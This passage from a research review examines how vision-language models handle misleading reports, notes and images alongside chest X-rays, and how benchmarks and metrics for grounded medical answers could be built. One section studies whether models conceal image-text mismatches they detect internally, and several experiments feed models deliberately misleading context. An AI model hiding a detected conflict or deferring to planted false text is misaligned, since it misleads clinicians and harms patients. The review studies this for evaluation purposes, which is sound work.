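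Restrepo and colleagues also gave the models up to five older reports, which GPT-5 had written to be misleading. Most were about other parts of the body, such as the knee or the brain. Accuracy fell from 85% to 71% for MedGemma 1.5, but only from 86% to 84% for GPT-5 and from 86% to 85% for Gemini 3 Pro. The two strongest models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, largely disregarded the old reports but relied heavily on text about the current case. This contradicts the researchers' conclusion that models treat all text as equally informative.

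### Reliable and misleading context

A model that changes its answer when it receives a misleading note may be following the note, or it may change its answer whenever the prompt changes. *MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) separates these two possibilities by giving each kind of context in a reliable and a misleading version. For each of 240 X-rays, a radiologist confirmed the main finding and chose a plausible wrong one for the misleading versions to suggest. The context could be the reason for the examination, the report of an earlier X-ray, a preliminary note on the current one, an earlier X-ray, or an arrow drawn on the image. Ten models had to choose one of 12 labels for each of the resulting 2,522 test items.

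The table covers only cases that a model had answered correctly from the X-ray alone, and averages the results over the ten models.

| Context | Switched to a wrong answer, reliable version | Switched to a wrong answer, misleading version | Share of misleading switches that chose the suggested finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the examination | 31.3% | 45.6% | 64.2% |
| Earlier report | 28.1% | 60.9% | 64.7% |
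| Preliminary note | 13.3% | 78.1% | 85.3% |
| Earlier X-ray | 29.2% | 35.7% | 18.0% |
| Arrow | 42.4% | 61.7% | 16.5% |

The models were unstable even when given the reliable versions. The switch rate with a misleading earlier X-ray was 35.7%, only 6.5 percentage points higher than with a reliable one, so the false suggestion can't explain most of those switches. For the preliminary note, the difference between the misleading and reliable versions was 65 points.

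Misleading text also influenced which wrong answer the models chose. Of the switches caused by misleading text, 74.6% were to the suggested finding, compared with 17.6% of those caused by misleading images or arrows. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the visual cues may have been less specific. A note names a finding, while an arrow only marks a location, and an earlier X-ray can suggest a finding only if the model recognises it there.

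These models rarely recognised findings. From the X-ray alone, they chose the right label 24% of the time on average, compared with 8.3% for guessing. The chest X-ray model NV-Reason-CXR-3B did best, at 35.8%, followed by MedGemma 1.5 at 31.7% and GPT-5.5 at 30.4%. Some of the correct answers that later flipped must have been lucky guesses, and those flips don't show that a model abandoned a finding it had recognised.

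In a small follow-up, telling GPT-5.5 that the X-ray was the primary evidence had no clear effect, and a similar instruction had not helped in the experiment by Restrepo and colleagues. Explicitly telling GPT-5.5 to prefer the X-ray when the context disagreed reduced switches after misleading notes from 76.7% to 41.1%. Lee and colleagues didn't repeat the reliable versions with this instruction, so GPT-5.5 may have become better at resolving conflicts or may just have started to disregard text.

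### Why don't the models object?

A model given the wrong report could point out the mismatch. Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter (2026), in *Uncertainty, Not Concealment*, gave four older open-weight models a chest X-ray with a report and asked whether the visual evidence supported the report, contradicted it or was inconclusive. They created mismatches by pairing normal X-rays with abnormal reports and abnormal X-rays with normal reports. None of the models labelled any pair a contradiction. Qwen2-VL-7B labelled more than 99% of the mismatched pairs as supported. The two LLaVA models often failed to give a valid answer, so their lack of contradiction labels is weaker evidence that they miss mismatches.

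A model that goes along with a report when the scan conflicts with it may be concealing a mismatch it has detected. Eldagla and colleagues argue instead that the model is uncertain, meaning that it never clearly resolves the conflict.

They first trained a probe to distinguish matched from mismatched pairs using the model's activations. Its AUROC was 0.64 to 0.65 across the four models, where 0.5 is chance. They interpret this as weak but real evidence that the activations reflect the mismatch.

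The probe could have reached that score without any information about the X-ray. There were 738 matched pairs, and the mismatched pairs seem to reuse the same X-rays, combining 257 normal ones with abnormal reports and 481 abnormal ones with normal reports. If so, 481 of the matched pairs had an abnormal report, but only 257 of the mismatched pairs did. A probe that detected only whether the report was abnormal would then have an AUROC of 481/738, or 0.65. Eldagla and colleagues list testing the probe on text alone as future work.

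In the steering test, the researchers calculated the average difference between InternVL2-8B's activations for mismatched and matched pairs, then added it to the activations while the model answered. If the model was detecting contradictions internally without reporting them, strengthening this mismatch signal should have made it report them. It labelled no pair a contradiction at any strength, though "inconclusive" answers rose from 8.5% to 16.9% (five more answers if the sample was 59, which fits the percentages). But if the signal mostly reflects whether the report is abnormal, strengthening it would not reveal contradictions even if the model had detected them.

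The researchers also removed the "inconclusive" option. InternVL2-8B then chose "contradicts" for 3% of the normal X-rays with abnormal reports and for none of the other mismatched pairs. This counts against concealment, but it doesn't fit uncertainty well either, because an uncertain model would probably choose "contradicts" more often with only two options. The spread of the model's output probabilities also didn't distinguish the mismatched pairs.

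The attention result is the main positive evidence for their account. InternVL2-8B tended to give the image less weight when the report didn't match it, which they interpret as the model suppressing visual information it can't reconcile with the text. The effect is very small. If we pick one matched and one mismatched image-report pair at random, the mismatched pair has the lower image weight 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Differences between normal and abnormal reports might also produce an effect of that size.

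The study gives some evidence against concealment in one model, but it doesn't establish that the models were uncertain. They may have been unable to read the X-rays well enough to notice a mismatch. Eldagla and colleagues did not check this, and they acknowledge that the study lacks a test of the models' capabilities.

Other experiments suggest that a model can register the image and still follow the text. In *CRAFT*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) added misleading sentences to questions about medical images. In the medical model Hulu-Med 4B, a probe detected the conflict between image and text with an AUROC above 0.97. It did so several layers before the layer where a second probe best predicted whether the model would follow the text. The first probe may have partly detected the presence of an added sentence rather than the conflict.

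Zhu and colleagues got stronger evidence by switching off six attention heads, which are small components that move information between parts of the input. On VQA-RAD, with the misleading sentence before the question, this cut the share of answers that followed the sentence from 44.6% to 14.4%. Switching off random heads cut it only to 40.8%. In most of the affected cases the model returned to the correct answer, so it must still have had usable information from the image. The intervention had few side effects on questions without a conflict, but it might also make a model worse at using helpful text.

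Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, found something similar with everyday images. When a model called a blue banana yellow, its activations usually reflected the unusual colour about as strongly as when it answered correctly. The ten models tested included Qwen2-VL and InternVL2, which had failed to report mismatched X-rays. A blue banana is much easier to recognise than a small effusion, so a model that detects the banana's colour could still miss the effusion.

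### When the scan contradicts the textbook

The blue banana conflicts with what the model learned in training, not with text in the prompt. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tests the medical version of this conflict with 100 images of unusual anatomy and 100 of typical anatomy. The questions are simple, such as how many kidneys the image shows or which side of the body the heart points to. The 25 models averaged 71% on typical anatomy and 28% on unusual anatomy. The table includes the "bias rate", the share of unusual images for which the model gave the answer that would be right for most people.

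| | Accuracy, typical | Accuracy, unusual | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three medical students | 91% | 83% | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 80% | 44% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 40% | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81% | 26% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 25% | 71% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on typical images, but on unusual ones about 95% of its errors were the textbook answer. A program that always gave the textbook answer without using the image would get nearly every typical case right, so a high score on typical images is weak evidence that a model can read scans.

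Larger models did no better on the unusual images. Qwen3-VL scored 25.0% with 2 billion parameters and 25.9% with 235 billion. Mentioning in the prompt that the anatomy might be unusual raised the scores of seven of the eight models by 4 to 14 points and lowered the score of the other. When models could answer "unsure", they did so for only 2.5% of the unusual images.

Mayer and colleagues also wrote prompts that falsely suggested unusual anatomy, and the models then did worse on images of typical anatomy. A sentence in a patient's record could mislead a model in the same way.

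### When is it right to follow the text?

Radiologists use text too. The review *Radiology reporting* describes a 1997 experiment in which five radiologists' average accuracy rose from 77% to 80% when they had clinical information. The systematic review *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* includes one study in which a tentative diagnosis made readings of chest X-rays more accurate, and another in which the patient's history made no significant difference.

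Text can also mislead radiologists. In *An Avoidable Cognitive Error in Chest Radiography*, Haddad, Salame and Tack (2023) describe a man with repeated pneumonia whose X-rays had shown an object in his airway for two months. The radiologist's report didn't mention the object, but the treating doctor spotted it. Haddad and colleagues use the case to warn about the influence of earlier reports. *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* recommends reading the images before earlier reports, and *Errors in Radiology* recommends reading them before the patient's history.

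A model that follows the text is therefore not always making a mistake. In the experiment by Restrepo and colleagues, GPT-5 was right 83% of the time with only the text and 67% with only the X-ray. Suppose its errors with the two inputs are independent. In ordinary cases where the two answers disagree, the text would be right

0.83 × 0.33 ÷ (0.83 × 0.33 + 0.17 × 0.67) = 71% of the time

GPT-5 would do best to follow the text in all of these cases. That counts as an error in the experiment because every replacement text is deliberately wrong. However, a doctor who wants a second reading of an X-ray gains nothing from a model that repeats the report.

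To separate a reasonable preference from a bias, researchers can vary how strong each piece of evidence is. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, did this by blurring images and replacing words in texts. They first measured how far each input alone moved a model towards one of two answers, then predicted its choice when it had both:

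log-odds of the text's answer = *β*ₜ*e*ₜ + *β*ᵥ*e*ᵥ + *π*₀

Here *e*ₜ and *e*ᵥ are the strengths of the text and the image, *π*₀ is the model's preference without either, and the *β*s are the weights the model gives to the two inputs. A model with *β*ₜ = *β*ᵥ = 1 weights each input at its measured strength.

Suppose a model has no initial preference between two answers, the text alone favours one by 9 to 1, and the image alone favours the other by 3 to 1. If the model weights the text and image equally, the log-odds of the text's answer are ln 9 − ln 3 ≈ 1.1, so it chooses that answer 75% of the time without being biased towards the text. Even if it gave the image one and a half times its proper weight, it would still choose the text's answer 63% of the time. But if the text favoured its answer by only 2 to 1, a model with equal weights would prefer the image's answer, and a model that still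 preferred the text's answer would be giving the text too much weight.

The formula predicted the choices of four small models well, and Barua and colleagues conclude that models appear to trust text largely because the text is stronger evidence. They used photographs and documents, not scans. Their measure of strength also depends on what the model can extract from each input. If a model can't read X-rays, its reliance on the report counts as reasonable under the formula, even when a radiologist could easily see that the report is wrong.

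Another approach is to ask about something that the context can't change. *Trick-or-Treat* (Banerjee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) paired 40 real chest X-rays with synthetic photographs of patients. In each case, one photograph shows a sign of the disease that the X-ray suggests, such as chickenpox blisters, and the other shows something similar but unrelated, such as acne. The X-ray may reasonably affect the diagnosis but not what the photograph shows, so the researchers scored only the description of the photograph. The table shows how often models described a clinically significant abnormality that wasn't there.

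| Model | Matching photograph alone | With X-ray | Unrelated photograph alone | With X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25.0% | 17.5% | 25.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.5% | 2.5% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10.0% | 7.5% | 35.0% | 45.0% |

The X-ray helped when it fitted the photograph, but the models reported more false findings when it didn't. With 40 photographs in each group, this increase was statistically significant for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra but not for Gemini 4 Argon. The false findings tended to fit the X-ray. For example, GPT-6 Astra correctly described a port-wine stain (a harmless birthmark) from the photograph alone, but called it bruising when the X-ray suggested an injury. In these much newer models, an image could therefore suggest a specific false finding, which images rarely did in MC-CXR.

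## What would a benchmark for medical answers from images and retrieved evidence need?

To score an answer like the one about the small pleural effusion, a tester has to decide beforehand which source takes precedence for each claim, then compare every claim with the patient's scan and the retrieved texts. As of December 2026, no published benchmark appears to do this, though several include some of these steps.

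### The closest candidates

*TEMMED-BENCH* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can follow a patient over time. A model receives chest X-rays from two visits and must identify what changed. A search program adds the most similar pair of X-rays from a collection of 17,144, usually from another patient, along with the report describing the change in that pair. The benchmark has 2,000 yes-or-no questions, 1,000 reports to write, and 862 questions that ask which of three pairs fits a description.

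Retrieval raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the yes-or-no questions from 51.7% to 64.9%. But when Zhang and colleagues removed the patient's own X-rays and left only the retrieved material, which was mostly about other people, its accuracy rose further to 69.6%. Many reports describe a stable condition, so another patient's report may help the model guess. The images do matter for some models, since replacing the newer X-ray with a random one lowered o4-mini's accuracy from 79.2% to 54.2%. Still, a correct answer on this test doesn't show whether the model based it on this patient's evidence or another's.

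Any benchmark with retrieval needs a baseline that submits the top retrieved report, unchanged, as the answer. When Zhang and colleagues tested this on MIMIC-CXR, the copied report scored 23.8 for similarity to the real report, compared with 18.7 for MMed-RAG, the system whose training included swapped images.

*CURE* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 radiology teaching cases that the website Eurorad published in 2025. A case has eight images on average, and the papers it cites serve as the correct evidence. The table shows how often three models put the right diagnosis first.

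| Model | No evidence | Papers the physicians cited | Ordinary search | Agent searching the web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.4% | 73.4% | 15.4% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 34.2% | 70.6% | 28.4% | 36.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.8% | 79.2% | 10.2% | 16.4% |

Gu and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is search rather than reasoning. But Gemma 3 12B, a small model that rarely found the diagnosis by itself, beat GPT-5.2 once it had the cited papers. Physicians who write up a case tend to cite papers about the disease they found, so the papers probably reveal the diagnosis. The multiple-choice version hardly tests the use of images, since GPT-5.2 scored 87.0% from the patient's history alone and 87.4% with the images.

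*CURE* also sorts diagnoses by whether the evidence supports them. With ordinary search, an average of 57.3% of diagnoses across 16 models were wrong but grounded in the retrieved papers. The paper doesn't explain how grounding was assessed, and it labels whole diagnoses rather than individual claims.

Other projects cover less of the problem. MedFaith-Eval, from *MedAgent-R1*, has 800 questions, and for each one physicians listed the claims a faithful summary should contain. However, it checks claims only against retrieved documents. Acharya and colleagues test only the search, and Chen and colleagues retrieve pages as images but ask text-only questions. The next table compares the closest candidates, including some from earlier sections.

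| Test | Patient image | Retrieved evidence | Claim-level scores | Mismatched evidence | Abstention | Expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEMMED-BENCH | Yes, two visits | Yes, mostly other patients | No | Swapped images, one model | No | Radiologists' reports |
| CURE | Yes | Yes, research abstracts | No | Only by accident of search | No | Cited papers, small physician checks |
| Idoko and colleagues | Yes | Yes, other patients' reports | 14 finding labels | Yes | No | Radiologists' reports |
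| MC-CXR | Yes | No, notes supplied by the testers | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| MedRAGChecker | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | A small sample |
| MRAG-Suite | No, general images | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| VLM-DeflectionBench | No, general images | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Claim-level scores matter because accuracy alone doesn't capture some of the decline in a model's responses when it loses the image. When testers replaced the images in *OpenMedReason* (2026) with blank ones, accuracy fell by about 25%, but a checklist score for the written reasoning fell by 30–51%.

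A medical benchmark that combines images and retrieved text has to specify which sources may support each claim. *MultAttnAttrib* (2026) includes a prompt for a judge model that checks separately whether the image and the text support an answer, then bases the rating on the weaker of the two. That works for questions designed to need both, but it would give a low rating to correct advice about the effusion, because the advice comes from a guideline and the X-ray can't support it. Software can help trace claims to their sources. In *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026), a method based on a model's attention weights reached an F1 of 82% for citing the image correctly in 257 summaries of medical conversations.

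### A report is an incomplete record of the image

The easiest answer key to get for a scan is the radiologist's report, but radiologists write for the doctor who ordered the scan and leave things out. For *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026), two radiologists re-read X-rays from the public CheXpert collection. When at least one of them saw an enlarged heart, the original report didn't mention it 43.8% of the time, the highest rate of the three findings they checked. Some of these cases may be disagreements, since one radiologist's "probably" was enough to count. Even so, a model graded against these reports could often lose points for correctly reporting an enlarged heart.

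Published case reports also describe only the parts of an image that the article needs. In *A Source-Grounded Framework for Constructing and Evaluating Progressive Multimodal Diagnostic Dialogues* (2026), only 12% of o4-mini's claims about images matched what the articles said about their figures. Many of the other claims were probably wrong, but a true claim also counts as an error if it is about a part of the image that the article doesn't describe.

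Judge models can also reject a true statement when the written record of an image leaves out a normal finding. In an example from *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (2026), two judge models checked the sentence "No pleural effusions", which was true of the X-ray, against a record that didn't mention effusions but did state that no other abnormalities were visible. Both rejected the sentence, then accepted it when the record explicitly said there were no effusions.

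One response is to score generated reports without a reference report, as *RadRef* (2026) does. Two radiologists marked the errors in 100 generated reports and in the radiologist-written reports on the same X-rays. The metric agreed with them about which report in each pair was better in 63.0% of cases, or 68.5% with a more robust set-up. Chance agreement would be 50%, so the metric can't yet replace an answer key.

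Experts therefore have to read the images again and mark each item on a checklist as present, absent or impossible to judge. For the effusion case, the checklist would include lines and tubes, so that the false mention of a PICC line can be checked. The experts should also work without seeing a proposed answer. Reviewers of *OpenMedReason* who saw the marked answers confirmed all 100. In *M2-Verify*, experts who judged medical claims without seeing the labels agreed 65.4% of the time, compared with 79.6% for general science. The tasks differ, but when reviewers have already seen the answers, their confirming every one is weak evidence that the answer key is right.

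### How radiology metrics weigh errors

Missing a collapsed lung in a radiology report is a more serious error than getting a word wrong about an old rib fracture. Metrics for these reports differ in how they account for the severity of errors.

RadFact, introduced in *MAIRA-2* (2024) along with a model that writes chest X-ray reports, ignores severity. A language model checks each sentence of one report against the other:

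logical precision = generated sentences that the reference report entails ÷ all generated sentences

logical recall = reference sentences that the generated report entails ÷ all reference sentences

The MAIRA-2 model had a RadFact precision of 52.9% on MIMIC-CXR. Its scores were a little above 70% on another dataset, where a radiologist reviewed 20 of its reports. The radiologist accepted 123 of the 135 sentences (91%) unchanged and judged that 23 of the 25 errors had minor consequences or none. The evidence is limited to one radiologist and 20 reports, but it suggests that RadFact rejects many sentences that a radiologist would accept.

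Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, count only errors that could change a patient's care:

GREEN = matched findings ÷ (matched findings + clinically significant errors)

A fine-tuned language model sorts errors into six types: invented findings, missed findings, wrong locations, wrong severities, invented comparisons with an earlier scan, and omitted comparisons with an earlier scan.

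Suppose the reference report for the effusion case reads "Small right effusion. No lines or tubes." The answer's four claims get a RadFact precision of 1/4, because the reference entails only the claim that there is an effusion. The dangerous advice to drain it and the harmless sentence about heart failure lower the score equally. GREEN gives 1/2 if its model classifies the invented PICC line as a significant error and 1 if it doesn't. None of GREEN's six error types covers bad advice, so the advice to drain the effusion, the most dangerous claim in the answer, may not affect the score.

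Ostmeier and colleagues tested GREEN on ReXVal, a dataset in which six radiologists counted the errors in 200 reports. Two radiologists differed by 0.83 significant errors per report on average, and GREEN differed from a radiologist by 1.02. Kendall's tau between GREEN's score and the radiologists' total error counts was 0.63, where 1 means that two rankings order every pair of reports the same way and 0 means that they are unrelated.

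*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in accounting for the severity of errors. It extracts the findings from both reports, matches them, and grades each one as critical, urgent, notable or routine, depending on why the doctor ordered the scan. For example, leaving out "no pulmonary embolism" is a critical error if the doctor suspected an embolism, but a routine one if nobody asked about it. It then counts the errors above the routine level.

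On ReXVal, most of RadMatch's gain over GREEN seems to come from counting errors rather than from its elaborate matching. RadMatch reached a tau of 0.79, compared with 0.63 for GREEN's ratio, but Ostmeier and colleagues report a correlation of 0.79 for a plain count of GREEN's errors. A single prompt asking RadMatch's judge model to count the significant errors reached 0.81. The matching also lets a radiologist trace each counted error to a finding. A separate comparison, *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026), is more favourable to RadMatch, whose correlation with radiologists' counts of significant errors was 0.49, compared with 0.40 for RadFact and 0.35 for GREEN.

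Such a benchmark is hard to build partly because radiologists disagree about how severe an error is. Corbière and colleagues had pairs of radiologists mark errors in 300 altered CT reports. Agreement between radiologists, measured by tau, was 0.69 for the total number of errors but only 0.40 for the number of significant ones. Claude Opus 4.8 had inserted errors that were all meant to be significant, but the radiologists rated only 29% of the errors they found as significant. Benchmark designers should therefore ask experts separately whether the evidence supports a claim and what could happen to the patient if a doctor acted on that claim. They should publish the agreement for each question.

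Older metrics are riskier still. *RadEval* (2025) found that GREEN was the most reliable single metric for significant errors, while CheXbert gave higher scores to reports with more of them. Studies of retrieval often use CheXbert labels. *Fact-Aware Multimodal Retrieval Augmentation for Accurate Medical Radiology Report Generation* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that retrieval raised F1 on five of these labels from 0.50 to 0.60. An idealised version that used the stored report closest to the patient's real one scored 0.97 on the labels but only 0.52 on a measure of detailed medical terms and relations. A report can therefore have almost perfect labels while much of its detail is wrong.

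*CRIMSON* (2026) weights errors by severity and gives a score of zero to a report that lists only normal findings. This is a useful baseline because radiologists often start from such a template. When Corbière and colleagues compared CT models with one fixed normal report, 38 of 41 model-dataset combinations left more significant errors than the template did. One model, Merlin, reported a hysterectomy in 86% of the cases whose reference report described a prostate.

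### Dating and ranking the evidence

Existing question sets don't adequately test whether a model relies on outdated guidelines. *RAG-X* (2026) includes 59 expert-written questions about 11 guideline documents from the United States Preventive Services Task Force, but they test whether a system can find and extract information from one body's recommendations.

Each passage in a benchmark would need at least a publication date, an issuing body, a description of the patients it covers, and a note of any later version. Each question would need a date too, so that a model answering a question dated 2024 isn't penalised for missing a guideline recommendation from 2026. The physicians who checked *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) looked for a related mistake, questions that revealed information from a visit that hadn't yet happened.

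Dates can't settle every conflict between sources. A current national guideline would normally outrank a single case report, but *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) builds its questions from published case reports because guidelines don't cover those patients. If two current guidelines disagree, the model should report both instead of treating one as the right answer. Experts should also record separately whether a passage supports the claim and whether doctors still recommend what it advises.

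### Private records and public questions

Ostmeier and colleagues note that sending patients' protected information to a commercial model typically requires removing identifying details and getting approval from a review board. Corbière and colleagues avoid this by running their judge model on two consumer graphics cards inside the hospital, and share their CT reports only under a data use agreement. But if only the developer can run the model being tested, the scan still has to leave the hospital.

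Public cases are easier to share but may end up in training data. Gu and colleagues chose cases from 2025 because the models they tested had stopped training earlier, but newer models may have trained on those cases. Their web-searching agent could also have found the original cases on Eurorad, which is public. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (2026), accuracy was markedly lower on real consultations than on public benchmarks. Leaked questions could explain the gap, but so could harder cases and poorer photographs.

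*ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) keeps 28 of its 32 real cases private, and developers are invited to have their models tested on them. This protects the questions, but outsiders can't check them for errors. Another option is to keep writing new questions, as *A Living Benchmark* does from patients' records. Two of its 15 physicians reviewed each entry, which left 508 questions. An answer was kept if at least one reviewer found nothing wrong with it, which is too lenient for a test of harmful errors.

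### Ultrasound, sound and video

Ultrasound makes up 12.6% of the imaging in *CURE*, but the published scores don't separate it from CT and MRI. *Harnessing Medical Visual-Language Models with Agentic Evidence Management* (2026) has 2,494 questions about breast ultrasound, endoscopy, chest X-rays and CT. It adds an outline of the relevant region in several visual styles and measures how the model uses the outline. The outlines sometimes helped the model and sometimes misled it, even though they marked the right place. This tests how models use added evidence, but the evidence comes from the same image, not from a search.

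Neither benchmark includes heart sounds, lung sounds or surgical video. Answer keys for these would need times as well as findings. A claim about a heart murmur depends on when in the heartbeat the sound occurs, and a claim that a surgeon closed a vessel before cutting depends on the order of the two events. Requiring a model to cite a time range, as in the general-purpose test by Wan and colleagues, could make positive claims easier to check, but not claims that something never happened.

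### Twelve conditions and 48,000 judgements

To find out what an answer depends on, testers have to vary the image and the retrieved evidence separately. The image can be the patient's own, another patient's, or missing, and the evidence can be relevant, irrelevant, contradictory, or absent, which gives 12 conditions. Earlier papers have done parts of this. *Beyond Accuracy* compared real, blank and shuffled medical images, and *MedGEN-Bench* (2025) paired images with mismatched instructions. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) removed, corrupted or contradicted the evidence for 2,079 general questions to see whether models would abstain.

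The right response changes with the condition. If the model gets the X-ray with the effusion and a relevant guideline, it should report the fluid and advise watching it. If the X-ray is another patient's and shows clear lungs, the model should report clear lungs, whatever the search returned. If there is no X-ray, the model should say so, though it could still explain what the guideline recommends for small effusions in general. A model that mentions an effusion in all 12 conditions is not using the image.

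With 200 questions, ten claims per answer and two experts, testing one model takes

12 × 200 × 10 × 2 = 48,000 judgements

At one minute each, that is 800 hours. This is possible, since the 18 experts in the text-only study by Kim and colleagues made over 80,000 judgements, but nobody could repeat it for every new model. Finding the questions takes additional work. Designers need to write about 800 questions to keep 200 if they first discard those that models can answer without the image and lose three-quarters of them, as B-Clean did.

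Labelling the images instead of the answers would save most of the repeated work. If two experts checked each of the 200 images against a list of 20 possible findings, they would make 8,000 judgements, and testers could reuse the labels for every model. The mismatched images could come from the same 200. Experts would still have to judge any advice in the answers and any finding that isn't on the list.

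Even 48,000 judgements can't show that a model is safe. Suppose it makes no harmful errors in *n* independent cases. The highest error rate *p* that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The limit *p* is about 1% for 300 cases and 1.5% for 200, and it would be 8.9% for the 32 cases in *ClinEdge*. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases. The 12 versions of a question, ten claims in one answer, or several scans of one patient don't count as independent cases, so adding patients helps more than adding conditions when testing for rare harms.

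### Where judge models can cut the cost

Judge models are already good at matching one written finding with another. When radiologists reviewed RadMatch's decisions on 60 studies, they confirmed 98.5% of its matches and 93.6% of the errors it counted, although they saw its verdict before giving their own. Comparing a pair of chest X-ray reports takes 7 to 13 seconds, so 2,400 answers of similar length would take less than nine hours. The choice of judge mattered little among larger models. GPT-6 Astra had no clear advantage over open models that a hospital can run itself, but the small MedGemma 1.5 4B was much worse. Once experts have labelled the images, a judge could therefore do most of the comparison between answers and labels. It could also flag descriptions of a missing image, since any such description is unsupported.

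People still need to judge how severe errors are, since radiologists downgraded 25 of the 100 errors that RadMatch classified as significant. People also need to check claims that only the image can settle, advice that depends on whether a guideline fits the patient, and a sample of each new model's answers to measure the automated judge's own errors. A judge that misses harmful errors also weakens the safety calculation. Suppose it catches only a quarter of them, roughly the share of clinician-marked errors that GPT-5.4 refuted in the study by Huang and colleagues. If it then flags no harmful errors in 300 cases, the upper limit on their true rate is 4%, rather than the 1% that would apply if it caught them all.

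In a mixed design, a judge would screen all 24,000 claims, and experts would check the ones it flags and a random sample of the rest. If the judge flags 2,400 claims and the sample has 1,000, two experts would make 6,800 judgements in total instead of 48,000. But if the experts find nothing harmful in the sample, up to 0.3% of the 21,600 claims the judge passed, or about 65, could still be harmful, even if the claims were independent.
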